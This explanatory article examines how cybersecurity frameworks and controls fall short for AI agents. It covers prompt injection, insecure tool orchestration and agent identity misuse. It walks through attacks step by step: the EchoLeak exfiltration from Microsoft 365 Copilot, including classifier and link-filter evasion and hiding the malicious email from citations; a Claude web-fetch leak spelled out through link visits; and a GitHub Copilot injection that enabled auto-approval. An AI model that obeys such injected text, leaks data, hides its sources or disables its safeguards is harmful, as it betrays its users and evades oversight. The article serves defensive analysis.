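# Why traditional cybersecurity frameworks do not give security teams usable instructions on prompt injection, insecure tool orchestration and agent identity misuse

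## What does a security team need from a framework?

A cybersecurity control framework is a published set of security outcomes, controls or safeguards that an organisation adopts and that auditors check it against. Organisations use frameworks to decide what to protect and to show customers and regulators that they have protected it. Most current frameworks were designed for software that executes fixed instructions and for accounts that belong to a person or a service. Organisations now also run AI agents, in which a language model reads text, picks tools and acts with somebody's credentials, and attackers have learned to manipulate them. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that collects logs, runs detection rules, sorts alerts and responds to incidents, is responsible for detecting these attacks.

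The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes in its introduction security challenges that "existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed to address". It later lists several of those frameworks as still relevant for infrastructure security. These statements can both be true, because a framework may cover the machine an agent runs on and still give a SOC nothing to do about the agent itself.

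### What each kind of framework produces

The word "framework" covers documents with very different contents. In February 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes federal security standards, published the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which is a list of outcomes (NIST, 2024). The outcomes are grouped under six Functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover), which are divided into 22 categories and then 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence describing a desirable state. The one on logging reads, "Log records are generated and made available for continuous monitoring." The organisation has to work out for itself which logs to generate, which fields to include and how long to keep them.

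NIST says the outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) "are not a checklist of actions to perform", and it repeats the point in a page of questions and answers. Because the 106 outcomes are general, NIST can apply them to offices, factories and cloud services, and it explicitly includes AI systems. Most organisations use the CSF voluntarily, though an executive order made it mandatory for US federal agencies.

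An organisation that wants something closer to an instruction turns to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually cited as SP 800-53. Many of the controls in this catalogue contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for details such as a number of attempts, a time period or a list of roles. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for US government use, fills in these blanks for its applicants. For example, its high baseline has capped concurrent sessions at three for privileged access and two for ordinary access. In future editions, FedRAMP intends to keep only the family, name and identifier of each NIST control and add its own parameters and guidance.

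The CIS Controls, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are a prioritised list of safeguards. Version 8.1 has 153, sorted into three implementation groups so that a small firm with one IT person knows where to start. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems. An organisation sets a scope, assesses its risks, chooses controls (an annex lists 93), records why it chose them, and undergoes an outside audit to get a certificate. The certificate is good evidence that the organisation follows this process, but much weaker evidence that any particular log exists.

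Other catalogues describe attacks and flaws. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. Each technique has an identifier that analysts attach to their detection rules. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw in software and hardware. Teams that patch software rely heavily on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives an identifier to each publicly known flaw in a particular product, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of flaws from 0 to 10.

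Repeated failed logins appear in nearly all of these. Open Security Architecture, a website that cross-references frameworks, matches the relevant NIST control to entries in more than a dozen other documents. The table combines some of these matches with the corresponding entries in ATT&CK and CWE.

| Framework | What it produces | Entry closest to repeated failed logins |
|---|---|---|
| NIST CSF 2.0 | Outcomes | PR.AA-03: users, services and hardware are authenticated |
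| NIST SP 800-53 | Controls with blanks to fill in | AC-7, Unsuccessful Logon Attempts |
| CIS Controls | Prioritised safeguards | Safeguard 4.10 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A management system, with an annex of controls | Annex control A.8.5 |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attacker techniques | T1110, Brute Force |
| CWE | Types of weakness | CWE-307, no proper limit on authentication attempts |
| CVE | Individual vulnerabilities | One record for each product with the flaw |
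| CVSS | Severity scores | The score for such a record |

### What a SOC does all day

A SOC works from telemetry, the log records and measurements produced by systems such as laptops, firewalls, mail servers, cloud platforms and the service that checks passwords. The team forwards these records to a central store, usually a SIEM (security information and event management) product, where analysts can search across them. Vendors publish instructions for setting this up. Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*, for example, pairs individual controls with product settings and describes how to stream audit logs on account changes into Microsoft's own SIEM.

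Different products name the same thing differently, so the SIEM first translates the records into common field names. Analysts then write detection rules, which are mostly saved searches with a condition, such as a set number of events of one type from one place within a set number of minutes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes classical monitoring as checking predefined data streams against fixed thresholds and predefined rules. It considers this approach too static for attacks that keep changing, which may well be right, but a fixed rule has the advantage that an analyst can read it and an auditor can test it.

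When the condition holds, the SIEM raises an alert and a person, increasingly with software help, triages it by deciding whether it reflects something harmful and how urgent it is. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or violates or threatens to violate law or policy. Analysts spend most of their day on events that turn out not to be incidents.

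If an event is an incident, the team contains it by disabling an account, cutting a machine off from the network or revoking a credential. The team also preserves the records, with proof that nobody has altered them, because investigators, insurers and courts may want them later.

The CSF has an outcome for each of these steps, from log generation (PR.PS-04) through triage (RS.MA-02) and containment (RS.MI-01) to the integrity of incident data (RS.AN-07), but it does not explain how to carry them out. NIST's incident-response guide no longer does either. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details change so often, and vary so much between technologies, that keeping them in one static publication "is no longer feasible". That is a reasonable decision, but it means the details have to exist somewhere else.

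### A definition of "actionable"

Security people call guidance "actionable" when they like it, and NIST uses the word for its own Quick-Start Guides. A stricter sense is needed to compare documents. Here a requirement counts as actionable if it names five things:

- an observable event, meaning something that leaves a record a SOC can collect;
- a condition that separates bad from normal;
- an owner, the person or team who must act;
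- a response;
- a test that shows the arrangement works.

This five-part test was written for this reference and does not come from NIST, ISO or any other standards body. Hardly any sentence in any framework meets all five parts on its own, and documents like the CSF are not written to do so. It is fairer to ask whether a SOC can start from a framework's sentence and meet all five parts by following published parameters, product settings, log documentation, attack catalogues and audit procedures. A SOC can usually do this for old threats.

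### Failed logins, from control to evidence

Take a sheriff's office that handles criminal records. Somebody outside is guessing the password of a records clerk.

The relevant control is AC-7 in SP 800-53. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it in the low, moderate and high baselines, so it applies to practically every federal system. Part (a) requires the organisation to limit a user's consecutive invalid logon attempts within a time period, but leaves both the number and the period blank. Part (b) requires the system to respond automatically when a user exceeds the limit. The organisation can choose to lock the account for a set time, lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt, notify an administrator, or take another action it defines.

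A sheriff's office does not get to choose freely, because the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) governs access to the records. myctrl.tools' *AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* reproduces the control with the policy's values in place: five attempts, 15 minutes, and a lock that lasts until an administrator lifts it. (According to Texas DPS, the state's public safety department, the FBI released a version 6.1 on 25 June 2026, so an office setting this up now should take its values from there.)

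Other organisations fill the same blanks differently. *SRG OS 000021 GPOS 00005*, part of the US Defense Department's hardening guides, sets operating systems to allow three attempts and then lock for 15 minutes. Tarleton State University's *AC-7* allows ten attempts and locks for at least 15 minutes. No single number is correct, because a stricter limit stops guessing sooner but also makes it easier for a prankster to lock people out by entering wrong passwords. NIST notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary for this reason. The FBI accepts more of these lockouts in its version.

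Next, the office's administrator turns the values into three Windows settings: the lockout threshold, the lockout duration and the time after which the counter resets. The threshold is five and the reset time is 15 minutes. A duration of zero keeps the account locked until an administrator unlocks it. AC-7, read literally, locks the account at the sixth failure, when the user exceeds the maximum of five. Windows locks it at the fifth, but the difference is harmless because Windows is stricter.

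The guessing starts at 02:10. For each wrong password, Windows writes event 4625, "an account failed to log on", with the account name, the time, the reason and usually the network address. At the fifth, it also writes event 4740 to record the lockout. These records exist because other requirements call for them. NIST lists event logging (AU-2) and the review of audit records (AU-6) among the controls related to AC-7, and ATO Pathways' *Account Lockouts Must Be Logged* covers a product-level check of the same name. Cloud platforms keep equivalent records, and myctrl.tools supplies a ready-made query for Amazon console logins recorded as "Failure".

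The SOC's rule counts failed logins (Windows event 4625) per account over 15 minutes and raises an alert at five. Splunk's *NIST SP 800-53 access control*, a guide from a SIEM vendor, treats monitoring login failures as a standard part of complying with the catalogue. The analyst who wrote the rule has labelled it T1110, ATT&CK's number for brute force. ATT&CK divides brute force into four variants. One of them, password spraying, avoids triggering AC-7's limit because the attacker tries a single common password against 400 accounts, and no account reaches five failures. A team that has read the ATT&CK entry adds a rule that counts distinct accounts per network address, which nothing in the wording of AC-7 would have prompted. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7 Mappings* link the control to ATT&CK to help teams make such connections.

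Windows has already locked the account after five failed logins by the time the night analyst opens the alert. She checks whether any attempt succeeded before the lock, whether the same address tried other accounts, and whether the clerk was trying to log in and had forgotten the password. Five failures do not prove an attack, but they take little time to check, and a clerk who made an honest mistake only has to make a phone call. She blocks the address, opens a ticket and attaches the records.

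Months later, an auditor wants proof. NIST (2022) publishes a companion volume, SP 800-53A, with procedures for verifying that each control is in place and meets its objective. Other governments have adapted NIST's assessment material. For example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* is a national version of a sister document, and organisations can use it to generate evidence for their contracts. Scanners can do some of the checking, and Tenable's *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* links AC-7 to automatic checks of the three Windows settings. The auditor can also ask who is responsible for the control (an interview question listed by myctrl.tools), look at the ticket from that night, and type five wrong passwords into a test account to see whether it locks.

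All five parts of the yardstick are now present, but AC-7 supplied only the event, the form of the condition and a list of possible responses. The FBI set the numbers, Microsoft provided the log record, the sheriff's office provided an owner, and SP 800-53A provided the test. These organisations could do this without consulting each other because a failed login is unusually unambiguous. The system determines whether the password matches, and everyone who relies on that result only has to count the failures.

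### Agents, tools and tokens

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition and provisionally defines it as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. Mechanically, an AI agent is a language model running in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. Lazer and colleagues describe the loop as planning, action and tool calling, with a short-term memory for the current task and a separate longer-term store.

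The model can only produce text, so software around it, called the harness, runs the tools. The harness gives the model a list of tools with a description of each, such as "search the mailbox" or "send a message". To make a tool call, the model outputs a tool's name and input values in an agreed format. The harness then runs the corresponding code and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model's next output may be another tool call or an answer to the user.

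The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open protocol that lets agents find and call tools on servers. An agent's software connects to a server, requests its list of tools, passes their descriptions to the model and sends the model's calls back to the server. Developers can add a calendar or a database without writing a new connector for each one. MCP and some similar standards let users allow or refuse particular tools, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that this protection depends on how carefully people implement the standards.

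The agent also needs permission to reach a mailbox or a file store, normally in the form of an access token, a string of characters that a login service issues once the user has agreed. Software sends the token with each request in place of a password. A token has limits, such as "read mail, for one hour", and in the common "bearer" form, anyone who holds it can use it. The accounts, keys, tokens and certificates that software uses are called non-human identities.

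Three threats follow from this arrangement.

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or web page.

**Insecure tool orchestration** allows individually permitted tool calls to combine into something nobody would have permitted. Orchestration is how an agent and the software around it select, order and connect those calls. For example, a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends messages are both ordinary, but connecting them can leak the files' contents.

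**Agent identity misuse** is the use of an agent's credentials or delegated authority for something its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) did not intend. An attacker may cause it, or the agent may exceed its task on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum illustrates prompt injection with an email whose hidden instructions lead a user's agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. With a few details added, the example can show all three threats. Suppose Priya, who manages a small firm's office, has connected an assistant to her mailbox and the shared drive, and asks it to deal with the week's invoices. One invoice contains white text on a white background with an instruction to find the current payroll file and send it to a given address for verification before payment. The prompt injection succeeds when the model treats this text as part of its task. The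 tool orchestration is insecure because the harness lets the model search the drive, open the payroll file and attach it to an outgoing message, all actions Priya allowed when she set up the assistant. The attack also misuses the agent's identity, because every request uses a valid token that Priya granted for office work to carry out the attacker's instructions.

The logs will contain a file search, a file opening and a sent message, all successful, under Priya's account and perhaps with the assistant's application identifier. None of these events is a failed login, so a rule that counts failed logins will not trigger.

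## Why can existing controls not specify a defence against prompt injection?

When Priya asks her assistant to deal with the invoices, the harness builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, her request and the text of each invoice. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives them to the model as a single sequence. The model predicts each new token from everything before it. Developers can put labels around the invoice text and train the model to give less weight to commands between the labels. But the labels are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those commands. No part of the model enforces a rule that it must obey Priya's request but only read the invoices.

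Older software had a similar problem with SQL, the language in which programs query databases. Suppose the firm's accounting program looks up invoices by supplier, and builds each query by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by an SQL command, which the database then runs. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database has already determined which parts are commands, so it treats everything the attacker types as a name to search for. Anyone can check for this fix by reading the source code.

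In a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns security professionals against treating prompt injection and SQL injection as the same problem. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and had noticed that people with web security experience often do this. He thinks prompt injection is closer to the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program with authority to act for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. His argument is about current models, and somebody may yet build one with a real boundary between instructions and data, but security teams have to write controls for the models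 their firms already use.

### What "valid input" would mean for an email

The nearest control in SP 800-53 is SI-10, Information Input Validation. Its single sentence requires the organisation to check the validity of its information inputs and leaves a blank for specifying which ones. Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* lists the control at the moderate and high baselines. For cloud services, FedRAMP fills in the blank with a requirement to validate all inputs and document any exceptions, which Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)* reproduces.

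NIST considers input valid if it matches a specified format and content, including character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. If a field accepts numbers from 1 to 100, "387", "abc" and "%K%" are all invalid.

None of these criteria help with the invoice. Its characters are ordinary letters, its length is normal and range checks don't apply to it. A list of acceptable values would have to contain everything a supplier might reasonably write. The firm should probably reject white text on a white background, but the attacker can put the same request in black under "payment terms". The firm's accountant might have good reasons to send Priya the sentence "Please send the current payroll file to the address below for verification". Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether Priya wants her assistant to act on it, and a validator cannot determine either from the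 text.

NIST adds six enhancements to SI-10. One requires the organisation to review and resolve validation errors within a set time, but an injected email produces no error to review. Another, SI-10(6), reads in full "Prevent untrusted data injections." That goal covers prompt injection, but the enhancement does not specify which event a SOC should look for, what condition should trigger action or how to respond.

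SI-10(5) is more useful because it restricts inputs to trusted sources, approved formats or both, as listed by the organisation. Priya's firm could let the assistant read mail only from colleagues, and an auditor could test the rule by sending one email from outside. The rule would block strangers' invoices, but it would also stop the assistant from reading any supplier's invoice. Email from a colleague's compromised account would still count as trusted.

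NIST's control on output, SI-15, has the same problem as SI-10. SI-15 requires organisations to check that a program's output is "consistent with the expected content". That works for a report with fixed columns, but an assistant that writes free text for many purposes has no expected content specific enough to check against.

### The weakness entry and the vulnerability record

MITRE's *CWE-1427* directly describes the weakness, in which a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from telling user input apart from the developer's directives. A researcher at the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November.

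MITRE gives a "High" effectiveness rating to sanitising input so that it contains no misleading or dangerous characters. The rating is correct for MITRE's own example, in which a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers and an attacker adds a demand for pirate verse after one of them. The program can accept only "CWE-" followed by digits because it never needed free text. David C advises caution with any filter for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He is right about an email assistant, which must accept free text, so developers should not assume that MITRE's rating applies there.

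Another of MITRE's examples is an agent that tells jokes and has a secret token in its instructions. MITRE adds instructions to refuse questions about the token and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". It then recommends designing the system so that the secret never enters the prompt. This is much better advice, because it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

CWE-1427 may not even be the right number for Priya's invoice. MITRE cautions in the usage notes that a different entry might be needed when a prompt includes third-party material that the developer should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the page for this weakness in its catalogue of defensive techniques, lists no countermeasures, although MITRE marks the page as experimental. Few people use the number so far.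 GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under it, the newest from August 2026.

The CVE record for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is more specific. As reproduced by GCVE (2025), it describes the flaw in one sentence, as command injection that allows an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Microsoft files the flaw under CWE-74, which covers injection of all kinds. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, preserves an earlier classification, CWE-77, for command injection. Microsoft used neither CWE-1427 nor any other entry specific to language models.

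Microsoft's severity score is 9.3 out of 10. It comes from a CVSS vector, a string of eight codes that describe the attack and its damage:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AV:N | The attacker can strike over a network |
| AC:L | The attack needs no special conditions |
| PR:N | The attacker needs no account |
| UI:N | The victim does not have to do anything |
| S:C | The damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component ("scope changed") |
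| C:H | High loss of confidentiality |
| I:L | Low loss of integrity |
| A:N | No loss of availability |

Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw 7.5 because they considered the scope unchanged and found no loss of integrity. The scope metric depends on whether the damage crosses from one security authority into another. Two competent teams disagreed on whether it did for a model that reads an outsider's email and an insider's files in one prompt, which suggests that the metric does not suit this kind of system well. CVSS also has no metric for how often an attempt succeeds.

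When a record like this covers ordinary software, the team looks up the affected versions, scans for them, installs the patch and scans again. Copilot is a hosted service, so the version field contains only a dash. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the record on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and nothing in the record identifies a log entry that would show whether anyone had used the flaw against them.

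Four months later, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) described a Copilot flaw with the same title, score and vector. The GCVE (2025) record of this later flaw lists Word Copilot as the affected product. These records are too brief to establish whether the two flaws had the same cause. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the software developer Willison (2025), gives better evidence that a patch closes one path and leaves the weakness in place. It describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

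### EchoLeak, step by step

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. According to the group's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

The attacker begins by sending an employee an email. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also divided the email into sections on everyday office subjects so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions.

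Later, the employee asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and puts everything in the same prompt. The email's instructions lead the model to add the most sensitive information it can find to the end of a web address, which then appears as a link in the answer. Microsoft's filter for removing external links missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, a notation for formatting text.

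A link only leaks the data if the employee clicks on it, so the researchers had Copilot output an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser blocked the image at first because Microsoft's content security policy, which lists the domains from which the page may load images, did not include the attacker's domain. The policy did include Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address it was given. The researchers routed the image request through that service, so a Microsoft server sent the secret to the attacker. They also wrote in the email that, for compliance reasons, it should not be mentioned, and Copilot's answer did not cite it.

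In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) matched each step to controls in SP 800-53. They worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack. The accounts include no customer logs, so the last column below is inferred from what such sensors usually record.

| Step | Controls, as matched by Reddy and Gujral | What a conventional sensor would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | SI-10 input validation, SI-8 spam protection, SI-4 monitoring | A delivered message with no malware |
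| Copilot retrieves it with internal data | AC-6 least privilege | An assistant reading items its user may read |
| Answer contains an external link | AC-4 information flow, SC-7 boundary protection, SI-4 | No network traffic until somebody clicks |
| Link becomes an image | AC-4, SC-7, SI-4 | A request that the browser blocks, perhaps with a report |
| Image goes through Teams | AC-4, SC-7, SC-7(3) access points, SI-4 | An encrypted request to a normal Microsoft address |
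| Answer omits the email | AU-3, AU-6 and AU-12, on audit records and their review | No visible sign; a log of retrieved items, if one existed, would include the email |

So a relevant control existed at every step. An organisation could have implemented and documented them all, and its SOC would still have had no condition to put in a detection rule. Analysts had no reason to distrust Teams until Ravia published. After that, a team could write a detection rule, for instance an alert for Copilot answers that load images through that Teams service. The classifier, the link filter and the domain list also belonged to Microsoft, so a customer's SOC could not tighten them.

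Ravia wrote that, to the best of the group's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. However, Aim Security's own question-and-answer page mentions two relevant settings. Data loss prevention tags mark material for special handling, and another option stops Copilot from reading external emails. The page is more convincing than Ravia's statement, because the attack cannot start if Copilot never reads the attacker's message. Blocking external emails amounts to SI-10(5) and has the same drawback as it would for Priya.

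### How often attacks succeed

EchoLeak shows that one well-prepared attack worked. Measured success rates give a better idea of how well models resist attacks in general.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on the largest recent test, a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, and every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the ranking is already of limited use to a buyer, but the results still show that the choice of model alone changed the rate by a factor of 17.

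*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, gives much higher numbers. It runs prepared attacks against agents on 40 tasks, and its main results cover more than 21,000 runs without added defences. A language model judge rated 19.6% of the attacks successful on average, while a fixed software check counted 15.4%. The rates also varied substantially between tasks. The gap between the judge and the check is itself a problem for anyone writing a control, because successful attacks lack the kind of agreed count that exists for failed logins.

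The two studies measured different things, so their results can both be right. In a competition, each idea that competitors try and discard counts as a failed attempt. A benchmark uses attacks that somebody has already selected, on its own tasks and with its own mix of older and newer models. Neither figure is the chance that a malicious email will work on a particular firm's assistant.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another test design, which comes closer to the position of a skilled attacker. The security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal agents. In each session, it chose a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text of any length and set a goal that the agent could carry out in a single turn. An automated attacker then wrote the injection. Gray Swan had trained this attacker on a range of strategies, including real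 techniques from its competitions. Gray Swan replayed the session on the model from the point of the injection and counted the attack as a success if the model carried out the goal. The report advises caution in comparing models, because replaying a session on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour and because the attacker had trained against Claude models. A model could therefore do well partly because the attacker had learned to beat a different one.

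### A pass mark for a defence that sometimes fails

If a vendor reduces the success rate to 1% per attempt and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table applies the general formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* attempts with success rate *p*, to the best and worst rates in the competition.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
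|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker can easily send a hundred emails, so a defence that works 99 times in 100 is weaker than it sounds. The chance that at least one email gets through is about 63% if the attempts are independent, but it could be higher or lower if they are not.

A hundred attempts that send the same text to the same model are hardly independent. In the extreme case, 1% of texts always work and the others never do, so an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen text still has only a 1% chance of success after 100 attempts. Differences between firms also matter. Suppose half of all firms have set up their assistants so that no attack works, and each attempt against the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 independent attempts the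 vulnerable firms each have an 87% chance of a breach and the others have none, so the average chance is 43%.

An attacker with access to the same commercial assistant as the target can also practise on their own account until they find a text that works. The target then sees only one attempt, which has a high chance of success. The same text may work on every firm that uses that assistant with similar settings. Defenders have a better chance when the attacker has to practise on the target, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

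Auditors have trouble with a rate like this. NIST's assessment procedures end in one of two findings, "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". For the account lockout at the sheriff's office, the auditor typed five wrong passwords and the account locked. The same test would have given the same result the next day. For prompt injection, she would learn very little from watching the assistant ignore one test email. Even 300 failed attacks in a row would only let her conclude, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. To conclude that it is below 0.1%, she would need roughly 3,000. Both figures again assume independent attempts, and also that her test attacks resemble the ones a real attacker would choose.

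Her result would also soon be out of date. MITRE recommends running each test case several times, because models do not always give the same output, and testing again whenever the model or its weights change. In a hosted service, the vendor decides when to make those changes. A workable requirement would need to specify a maximum rate, a set of attacks, a number of attempts and an expiry date for the result. SI-10 has a blank where the organisation lists the inputs to check, but it has no blanks for these four items.

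### Limiting the damage

Defenders of the existing controls can reasonably reply that a firm does not need to stop every injection if a successful one cannot do much harm. Least privilege (AC-6) limits what the assistant can reach, and information flow and boundary controls (AC-4 and SC-7) limit where data can go. Ordinary software enforces these limits outside the model, so an auditor can test them as pass or fail. For example, NIST's SC-7(5) requires organisations to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. SC-7(10) requires them to prevent exfiltration, the removal of data to the outside, and to run exfiltration tests at a set frequency.

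David C of the NCSC takes much the same view. He advises designers to put more effort into safeguards of this kind than into keeping malicious text away from the model, and to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has read a stranger's invoice would then have no more access to the payroll file than the stranger does. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

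EchoLeak gives the reply considerable support. Willison attributes such thefts to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, and the attack fails if the designer removes any one of these. Microsoft's domain list did stop the image request to the attacker's own server. Reddy and Gujral expect strict domain lists to block the automatic leak, but expect labelling untrusted text in the prompt to fail against it. They ran no experiments, but their comparison fits what happened.

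However, the limits have to be set correctly, and the Teams service shows how easily an exception can defeat one. A list of approved domains controls only where a request goes first, so an approved service that forwards requests can send it anywhere. The model must also be unable to change or bypass the software that enforces the limits. In August 2026, Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, received a CVE record for a flaw that let prompt injection bypass the consent step on a tool that runs system commands.

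Permissions leave a lot exposed even when they work as designed. Copilot could open only the files its user could open, but one comment in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that those files may be sensitive. Tightening the permissions makes the assistant less useful. Under the rule that David C passes on, Priya's assistant could not check the firm's purchase orders after reading a supplier's invoice, because the supplier has no right to see those orders.

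Some attacks also need no outside channel. Suppose the hidden text in the invoice contains an instruction to record a new bank account for a regular supplier. The assistant reads one invoice and changes one cell in the payments spreadsheet, and no data leaves the firm. Priya's Friday payment to the supplier then goes to the attacker. Least privilege allows the change because updating that spreadsheet is part of the job Priya gave the assistant.

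## Why do controls on single tools miss harm from tools used together?

In ordinary business software, a developer decides which functions run and in what order, and a reviewer can read that order in the code before the program runs. With an AI agent, the model chooses each tool call during the task, so a reviewer cannot read the order in advance. The order may also differ the next time the agent gets the same task.

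In MCP, the agent's software requests a server's list of tools by sending a "tools/list" message. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the inputs the tool accepts (Padilla, *Exposed by Design*, 2026).

The tools aren't directly connected, so data passes between them through the model. Suppose Priya asks her assistant why a supplier's latest invoice is so high. The model might open the invoice, find an order number, search the firm's ledger for it and email the supplier about the difference. Each result affects which tool the model uses next and what input it writes. Tool descriptions also affect these choices because, as Padilla notes, the model treats them as trusted context. Anyone who controls one tool's result or description can therefore influence how the agent uses the others.

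This arrangement can fail in three ways, each of which needs different controls. Calls that are each permitted can be harmful in sequence, a tool or its description can change after it is approved, and a tool can have more power than the task needs with no step to catch a mistake.

### Twelve tools and sixty combinations

Separate tools, when used together, can also create the combination that Willison blamed for EchoLeak: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that MCP makes the problem worse because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A vendor that fixes its own product still can't control what a customer connects to it.

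Suppose Priya's firm has approved 12 tools for her assistant:

| What the tools do | Tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Read private data | Shared drive, payroll, ledger, customer list, staff calendar | 5 |
| Bring in outside content | Invoice inbox, web page reader, website contact form, courier tracking | 4 |
| Send data out | Email, file upload, supplier chat | 3 |

Each tool passes review on its own because, for example, the payroll tool can read salaries but can't send them anywhere, and the email tool can send messages but can't open the payroll file. But an attacker needs only one tool from each row, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Some combinations are more dangerous than others, since payroll data is worth more to a thief than the staff calendar.

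The firm can avoid reviewing all 60 combinations by labeling the 12 tools and applying one rule that stops any session that has used both private data and outside content from sending anything out. It can also remove the three sending tools, which leaves no risky combinations. Removing only two of them leaves 20.

The labels have to be right, though, and a flaw in Anthropic's Claude shows how easily one can be wrong. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Ayush Paul found it in 2026. Claude's web-reading tool could visit only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and text asking the assistant to find the user's profile by following the letters. Each visit complied with the tool's rules, but the sequence of visits spelled out the user's name, home city and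 employer in the site's logs. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

The web page reader in Priya's list may therefore belong in two rows. Counting it as a sending tool too raises the total from 60 combinations to 80, and in five of those the attacker needs only two tools.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counts 121 MCP servers with a tool that brings in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that can send data over a network. Only two have all three kinds of tool. A firm that checked each server separately for the full combination would flag those two and approve the rest. The counts don't measure how many people install servers from all three groups, so they can't be used to estimate how many agents are exposed.

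Some harmful sequences don't involve private data. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a flaw in the GitHub Copilot coding assistant. Hidden text in a bug report could lead the assistant to edit its own settings file and switch on automatic approval, so that it ran commands without asking the user. Editing files and running commands are both normal for a coding assistant, but here the edit removed the safeguard on the commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

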